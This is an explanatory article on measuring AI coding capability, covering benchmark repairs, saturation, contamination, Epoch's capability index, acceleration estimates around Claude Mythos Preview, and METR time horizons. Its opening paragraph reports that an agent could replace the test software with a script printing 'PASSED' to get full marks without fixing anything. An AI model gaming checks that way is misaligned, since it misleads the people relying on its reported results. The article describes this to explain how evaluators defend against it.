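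Dan and colleagues also stopped grading solutions in the environment where the agent had worked. Before, a program could replace the Python software with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without fixing anything. The new version applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and blocks the agent's network access except to the model. A more capable agent is presumably better at finding such shortcuts, so without these precautions, part of an apparent gain in programming ability could come from cheating.

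### When almost every model passes

The repaired benchmark is saturated for Claude Opus 5, which solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1, which solved 99.1%. A task can help rank two models only if one passes and the other fails. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, so at most ten tasks can help rank them. Adding more tasks of the same difficulty would do little to separate the two models.

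It can still separate weaker ones. Dan and colleagues also chose 51 harder tasks, on which scores range much more widely:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 2 points on the full set but by 31 on the hard tasks. Gemini is ahead of Sonnet 5 on the full set but far behind it on the hard tasks.

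The hard set has its own bias. Dan and colleagues considered a task for the set if at least two of five model families failed it. A model whose failures helped select the tasks will tend to do worse on them than an equally good model whose failures did not. The set also has only 51 tasks, so a single result near 59% has a standard error of about 7 points. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the top few models are too small to rank them.

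### Newer, private or harder tasks

Harder tasks delay saturation but don't solve the problem of leaked answers. One remedy is to use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ends. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect new software issues for the same purpose.

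LiveCodeBench, which Akli and colleagues call free of contamination by design, is free of it only for problems newer than the model, so a comparison of two models has to use problems newer than both. The 1,055 problems they used cover a long period, and 69 of them became easier for several models when the wording changed. Akli and colleagues think the original wording had led the models to familiar but wrong solutions. A problem's recent date therefore doesn't guarantee that it tests new reasoning.

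Dated problems also make it harder to measure change over time. If last year's model was tested on last year's contests and this year's model on this year's, a higher score could mean a better model or easier contests. To tell which, the evaluator has to run the old model on the new problems too, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

Another option is to keep the tasks private. SWE-bench Pro draws some of its tasks from private code, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, such as its GDPval benchmark of professional work. This makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can't check the tests. The audits of SWE-bench Pro found so many faults partly because anyone could inspect its public tasks, and a private benchmark could have just as many without outsiders knowing.

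Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they have to complete from the command line. In 2026, researchers were using version 2.1 and the related Terminal-Bench Pro. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, gives a score of 62.9%, plus or minus 2.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in one scaffold. That left plenty of room for improvement, but Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the score doesn't show how close the benchmark is to saturation now.

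### When is a comparison of sizes still valid?

The models should take the same version of the test, with the same scoring and network access. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tries to do this by testing every model in a uniform set-up. Scores from the original and repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro can't go on the same curve, because the repairs alone changed which tasks models could pass.

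Testing models with one shared scaffold and prompt is enough to compare them in that set-up. To support a broader claim about size or architecture, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with other reasonable scaffolds and prompts and report how much the gap between models changes. Limits on time, tokens and response length should be loose enough not to stop any model early, unless the evaluation is meant to measure performance under those limits, as when a buyer wants the best result for a fixed cost.

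Reruns and a large enough set of tasks are also essential. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. The results of two sizes of one model can differ on more tasks than the results of two scaffolds do, so an evaluator might need even more tasks to detect a gap of the same size.

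To attribute a gap in scores to model size, the evaluator also needs models with the same training data and later training. Sharing data makes unequal contamination less likely, but the larger model may remember more of it, so the tasks should still be newer than the data. Neither model should pass nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. If a small model solves 90% of them and a large one 99%, a harder test might show a much wider gap.

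## Can many benchmarks be combined into one capability scale?

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their ability is close to its level of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences near that level but not elsewhere. If the questions range from easy to hard, the test covers many more models, but few questions are at the right difficulty for each one, so the results are noisier. No single test could usefully rank both the first Codex models and today's coding agents, so researchers have tried to combine many tests into one scale.

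The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that is the plain average of three scores, for answering questions about a project's code, changing software and working in a terminal. The average is a fair comparison only if every model takes every test. If Artificial Analysis replaced one test with a harder one, every model's average would fall even though no model had changed.

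### A method from school exams

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, since 80% on an easy paper may be worse than 60% on a hard one. Psychologists and educational testers developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as *AI Measurement Science* explains. In a common version, a pupil of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

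σ(a(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The slope a determines how quickly it rises as ability increases.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In their version, θ is a model's capability, d is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and the formula gives the model's expected score on that benchmark.

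The same gain in capability changes a benchmark score by different amounts, depending on how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is 1 unit above the difficulty, 88% at 2 units above, and 98% at 4 units above. Going from 1 to 2 units adds 15 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10.

The formula can also be written as

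ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d)

where s is the score. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which also gave a more sensible scale for the Codex pass rates near 0% and 100%. What's new is that each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, so evaluators can convert scores on different benchmarks to the same units.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard test, both with a slope of 1. X's capability is then 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the tests are 2 units apart in difficulty. Model A is tested only on the easy test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test. Model B is tested only on the hard test and also scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the hard test and therefore 3 above the easy one. B is 2 units more capable than A, although they had the same score and no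 test in common.

Real slopes are also unknown, so two tests need several models in common. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They then used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ratios between these numbers, such as the 1.7 between GPT-5 and GPT-4, don't measure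 how many times as capable one model is as another, because they depend on the choice of zero.

The 38 benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified and several other coding tests, but neither HumanEval nor MBPP. Most of them test other skills, such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, so the scale measures general capability rather than programming alone.

### How fast has capability risen?

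Among models that were the most capable when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used no release dates, so the method did not force capability to rise steadily over time.

To estimate how much of the rise came from better algorithms, Ho and colleagues assumed that

θ = k ln C + b

where C is training compute. The constant k is how much capability rises when compute grows by a factor of e, and b is the quality of the training method, including the data. Within a family of models trained in the same way, b should be constant, so comparing sizes gives k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

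Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This is a compute-equivalent gain with capability as the target. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a much slower gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

The estimate of 6 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1 to 50. Converting a gap between two models into compute is uncertain for the same reason. Closing the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by scaling alone would take about 190 times as much compute with Llama 2's k of 0.20, and about 6,300 times as much with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12.

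The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the proportion varies with scale, at least for the change from recurrent networks to transformers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

### Can the scale detect an acceleration?

A safety team might want to know quickly if progress had sped up. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a speedup in artificial data where the rate of capability growth suddenly doubled. The method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and reports an acceleration if the second is steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months if the speedup applied to every model.

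But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the artificial datasets that had none, on average. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. A reported acceleration would therefore be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that progress had sped up.

On the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. The ratio, 1.95, was just below the researchers' threshold of 2. With so many false alarms, that result would be weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI's later data, which include models released up to August 2026, also suggest that growth sped up.

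### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, the formula is the same, but a Bayesian fit replaces the single best fit and gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart on the earlier scale, so one of those units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

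ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Because the slopes differ, the same gain in ECI looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI when only the scores are compared.

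In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. For models without such training, the rate had been 6 points a year. Epoch divided the data by type of model, whereas the earlier analysis estimated a breakpoint from the scores, so the two speed-up ratios are not directly comparable. Both analyses show that progress became faster in 2024.

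The same data include three families of open code models in several sizes, all from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3 billion | 62.9 | 46.7 to 77.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7 billion | 88.8 | 75.2 to 98.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 33 billion | 95.6 | 83.7 to 103.5 |
| StarCoder 2 | 3 billion | 87.9 | 73.9 to 97.1 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.1 to 101.7 |
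| StarCoder 2 | 15 billion | 104.4 | 93.3 to 111.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 billion | 87.3 | 63.1 to 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 88.1 to 110.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 107.2 | 94.2 to 115.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 112.7 | 102.3 to 119.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 116.1 | 106.5 to 121.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 119.2 | 109.6 to 124.3 |

Larger models score higher in every family. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the gain per doubling of parameters shrinks from about 10 points between the two smallest models to under 3 between the two largest. But StarCoder 2 gains much more from 7 to 15 billion parameters than from 3 to 7 billion, so the table doesn't establish a general rule for how gains change with size.

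The heavy overlap between the intervals of neighbouring sizes doesn't by itself put their order in doubt. Each interval gives a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are both far above these models. Much of the uncertainty is probably about how far down the scale the whole group belongs, and an error there would move all the sizes together.

However, these scores measure programming ability poorly. DeepSeek Coder, with 33 billion parameters, scores 95.6, while LLaMA-7B, an older general text model with about a fifth as many parameters, scores 96.0. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the ECI even if they are very capable in their field.

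### A version for software engineering

Epoch also publishes an index restricted to software engineering, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. This index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its coding scores alone. It includes only models with scores on at least two coding benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this version to compare Anthropic's models with their general scores. Most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general scores would suggest. A Claude model would therefore probably be better at coding than a rival with the same general ECI.

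But the coding index can't show how fast coding has improved over the long term, because Epoch rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. If coding had improved twice as fast as everything else between those two models, the index would still put them 20 points apart. It can still show that one model family has pulled ahead of others at coding, or that a single model has made an unusual jump.

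### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, reports that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect it to public data, so its values can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

Anthropic fitted one line to its leading models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first:

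| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio more than doubles when the breakpoint moves by one model. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, and no other Claude model took the lead in between. The slope of 67.4 therefore depends almost entirely on one model and its release date. If Anthropic had released the same model a month later, the slope would have been about a third lower.

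The ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the gains were above the earlier trend but attributes them to human work rather than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic gave no details, so outsiders can't check this explanation. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

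Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, put that model about 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. At the card's slope of 13.6 points a year, those leads equal about one month and five months of progress. Opus 4.7's small lead shows that the jump at Mythos Preview didn't immediately carry over to the company's other models. Because Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview, its score doesn't show whether Anthropic's frontier had returned to its old pace.

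An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, found a smaller lead, with Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend on average across many high-quality benchmarks. The lead was about three months on SWE-bench Pro, though the model may have memorised some of the answers.

Epoch has no general score for Mythos Preview, but its figures for other Claude models suggest that Anthropic did speed up. Anthropic's best score rose by 8.2 points between February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and November 2025 (Opus 4.5), then by 12.5 points in the six and a half months to June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). Over the same period, the frontier across all developers stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Fable 5 was the first Claude reasoning model to take the overall lead, so Anthropic may mostly have been catching up, which can double the slope for one company's models without any change in the pace of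 the field.

### Common factors and training compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a related method in 2024, called observational scaling laws. It uses existing models, so researchers don't have to train their own. They apply principal component analysis to the models' benchmark scores. This finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the results, a handful of these combinations, or factors, explain much of the variation.

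The next step is to relate the factors to training compute within each family of models. For one factor, z, this gives

z = u + v ln C

where u and v are constants for the family. Two families can have the same v but different values of u, for example because one had better training data. The family with the lower u would then need e^(Δu/v) times as much compute to match the other, where Δu is the difference between the two values. This step requires knowing each model's training compute, whereas the Epoch index needs only benchmark scores.

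Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested more directly whether a general factor exists. They analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, none of which tests coding. Of six possible structures, they preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at predicting answers left out of the fit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90. Six separate factors with no general one also scored 0.95, but explained the correlations between answers less well.

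The study also examined how consistently scores rise with model size. The reliability of this relationship was 0.97 for the general factor but only 0.53 for raw scores, which means that the effect of size on raw scores varied between settings by almost as much as its average strength. Some of the improvement probably results from the method itself, because raw scores rise at different rates on benchmarks of different difficulty and the general factor adjusts for this. Still, the result supports using a common factor instead of a raw leaderboard score to study the effect of size.

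### What does one number hide?

A model that improved only at programming would barely move on a general index. The first analysis by Ho and colleagues showed signs of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Several Claude models also scored lower than predicted on a test of recognising places in photographs. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found that the two main factors were general capability and a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

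A single number can still predict most scores reasonably well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. For a buyer choosing between two coding agents, the remaining 19% could easily matter more than a small difference in general capability.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. If one benchmark were split into two similar halves, the method would give it twice the weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. When Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index, an old model's score can change a little even if nobody has retested it. Developers can also train for the benchmarks in the index, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

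Evaluators can select the benchmarks they trust for a particular purpose or give them more weight, but this doesn't remove faults from the tests. If 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a perfect model would score 84%. With a slope of 1, the formula would place that model only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and scores on other tests would have to correct the error.

### Weak links between old and new tests

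In the earlier example, model X was the only link between the easy test and the hard one. If X had seen a few of the easy test's answers and scored 92% instead of 88%, the estimated distance between the tests would grow from 2 to about 2.4 units. So would B's lead over A, although neither A nor B had changed.

Links between old and new benchmarks are especially unreliable. A strong model gets nearly everything right on an old test, and a weak model gets nearly everything wrong on a new one, so neither score helps much in measuring how much harder the new test is. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet.

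Epoch has added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The index's intervals show where the scale is least precise. The interval for Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters is 36 points wide, which is more than the best models' scores rise in two years at the current rate. The interval for GPT-5.2, which is close to one of the two fixed models, is about 3 points wide.

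### Are equal steps really equal?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 points should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the choice of curve, which the data can't settle. If an evaluator replaces every capability θ with e^θ and adjusts the formula to match, all the predicted scores stay the same, so the new scale fits the data equally well.

The distances between models would be very different, however. On the original scale, the steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56 units. On the new scale, they are about 3.1 and 6.1 units, so the second step is about twice as large. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but progress looks steady on the original scale and accelerating on the new one.

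To justify one scale over another, researchers need evidence from outside the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues compared capability with time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. In the same test, a line based on SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average.

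## Can capability be measured by the difficulty of the tasks a model completes?

Time horizon, which Ho and colleagues used as an outside check on their capability scale, is expressed in hours of human work, a unit that is easy to understand. It is one of several measures in which researchers first grade tasks by difficulty and then find the hardest grade a model can handle. Khlaaf and colleagues proposed an early measure of this kind for code in the 2022 paper where they also raised the problem of comparing model sizes.

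### Grading the specification

Khlaaf and colleagues proposed measuring capability by grading the specification a model is given. They rejected two existing measures of program complexity, cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) and algorithmic complexity (how the running time grows with the input), because both describe the finished program. Under those measures, a convoluted answer to a simple request could look more impressive than a short answer to a difficult one.

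The grade depends partly on the specification's level of abstraction. A high-level specification states what a system is for, such as "let library members reserve books". A low-level one follows from design decisions that someone has already made, such as "return the titles in this list that start with a given letter". A model given a high-level specification has to work out many low-level requirements before it can write any code.

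The other part is the reasoning that the specification demands. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted these attributes from formal specification, in which engineers describe a program's behaviour in mathematical logic, and tried them on Codex:

| Attribute | What the model has to handle | How Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Choosing a design that spans several modules | Worked best within one function or module |
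| Variable interdependencies | Variables whose values depend on one another | Promising with two or three, poor with four or more |
| Temporal reasoning | Bad states that must never occur, and goals the program must eventually reach | Fairly good on short cases, such as avoiding division by zero, but failed on complex, unusual ones |
| Concurrency | Processes that run at the same time and share data | No correct solutions where processes had to be synchronised or take fair turns |
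| Nondeterminism | Programs whose output can differ between runs on the same input | Good at random numbers and standard machine-learning code, less reliable on uncommon requests |
| Hyperproperties | Guarantees that depend on comparing several runs | Too weak to make a meaningful test |

Chen and colleagues give an example of Codex's trouble with variables. The prompt describes a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of x, y, z and w. Codex's program left w unchanged and returned only z times w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right answer is 16, but the program returns 12.

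Concurrency errors can be harder to spot. This code for a bank account looks correct:

```
if balance >= amount:
    balance = balance - amount
    pay_out(amount)
```

Suppose the account holds 100 and two people each withdraw 80 at the same moment. Both balance checks can run before either subtraction, so the bank pays out 160. The program needs a lock that lets only one withdrawal run at a time. Without the lock, the program would still pass a unit test that makes one withdrawal after another, so the error might not lower the pass rate.

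Checking a hyperproperty requires comparing multiple runs of a program. For example, if a login page shows "wrong password" for real accounts and "no such user" for others, each message is accurate, but anyone can compare them to find out who has an account.

Khlaaf and colleagues' "improbable" grade for the weapons hazard depended on these results, which show how Codex handled high-level specifications. A HumanEval score could not have supported the grade because HumanEval contains no such specifications.

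However, the attributes have serious weaknesses as a scale. Within one module, Codex's success depended more on how much similar code was in its training data than on how abstract the specification was. A single word in the prompt could also determine whether the result was correct. Codex had trained mainly on Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby, while programmers usually write concurrent or cryptographic systems in languages such as C and C++. Its failures on those attributes may therefore have come partly from a lack of examples.

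Khlaaf and colleagues also acknowledge that a human expert must put significant effort into interpreting and classifying the outputs. The framework doesn't combine the attributes into a total score, so if one model can track five variables but can't handle concurrency, and another has the opposite strengths, it doesn't determine which is more capable.

### Adding one step at a time

Chen and colleagues also built an automatically graded test whose difficulty they could control exactly. They wrote 13 simple string operations, such as making a string lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them together to form function descriptions. Each extra operation cut the 12-billion-parameter Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

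At that rate, a model that solved half of the one-step problems would solve only 0.6% to 3% of the five-step ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a human programmer who can chain two such operations should be able to chain any number.

A model's chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of its chances of getting each step right, as with a program in which every token must be right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the chain falls to 50% after about 6.6 steps. At 99%, it falls to 50% after about 69 steps, roughly ten times as many. The length of task a model can complete may therefore grow very quickly even when its reliability on each step improves only modestly.

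Real software tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so evaluators need another way to measure their length.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

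The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks under the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times these professionals take when they succeed. The model makes six attempts at each task, in a scaffold that METR chose after trials on a separate set of tasks. How long the model takes doesn't matter, and it is typically several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

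METR next fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and α and β are fitted constants for that model. This is nearly the same formula as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is

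t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At p = 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.41 (β), which is enough to reduce a 60% chance to 50%. An improvement that raised the model's log-odds by that much on tasks of every length would double its horizon. Changing the scaffold alone raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost ten points, so a doubled horizon doesn't have to mean a radically better model.

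### The series so far

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
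| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The first five estimates come from METR (2026), the January announcement of the current suite. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the curve fit. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which was published after the correction.

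The rate of growth depends on where the trend line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, current suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days and about 17-fold with one of 89 days. The January figures in the right-hand column also predate the correction, and the top one uses old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.

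The two suites share most of their tasks but give different ratios between models' horizons. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original suite and is about 91 times as long on the current one. When METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the first GPT-4's fell by 35%.

METR attributes little of this to the software. When it ran the original tasks in both the old and new systems, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All these changes were within the confidence intervals, though o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old system.

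METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

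### Is every doubling equally hard?

Human time is an easy unit to interpret, but equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in capability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models.

They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. In their main version, the chance of success depends on

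α − βθ

where α is the model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. The difficulty is the value of the curve at the task's human time, plus one adjustment for the family of similar tasks it belongs to and another for the task itself. All the models share the same curve. It predicted results left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So tasks that take people half an hour were not much harder for the models than tasks that take a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

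GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond the top. Some of the 17-fold increase in horizon between them may therefore have required relatively little improvement. If so, the horizon overstates that period's progress compared with progress since. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, because the fit doesn't use the models' release dates and so can't force the horizons to follow a trend.

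### Are long tasks just chains of short ones?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for METR's results. Perhaps a long task is a chain of many small steps, and a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/t₅₀)

If doubling the length of a task squared a model's chance of success, the model's 80% horizon would be log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, that would be 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

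The two formulas give very different pictures of the same model:

| Task length | Success by METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 6% |

According to METR's curve, Opus 4.5 fails surprisingly often on short tasks and succeeds surprisingly often on long ones. However, the ratio between one model's 50% and 80% horizons isn't strong evidence. The interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the 80% horizon falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's straight line fits badly.

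Figures that don't depend on METR's curve also show success falling more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, when a constant failure rate would have predicted about 5% for the longer tasks.

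A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them.

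Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, averaging over different tasks lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 22 minutes and to 50% at about 130 minutes, a ratio of about 0.16. As tasks get longer, its success rate falls much sooner on the difficult half than on the easier half. The same averaging effect made pass@k improve slowly at large k.

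Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, for example by running tests, so an error doesn't always end the attempt. In Chen and colleagues' chaining experiment, Codex had no chance to do this and the steps were all of a similar kind, so a constant failure rate fits that setting much better.

Some data can't distinguish between the formulas. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both formulas to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing short programs. Both ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

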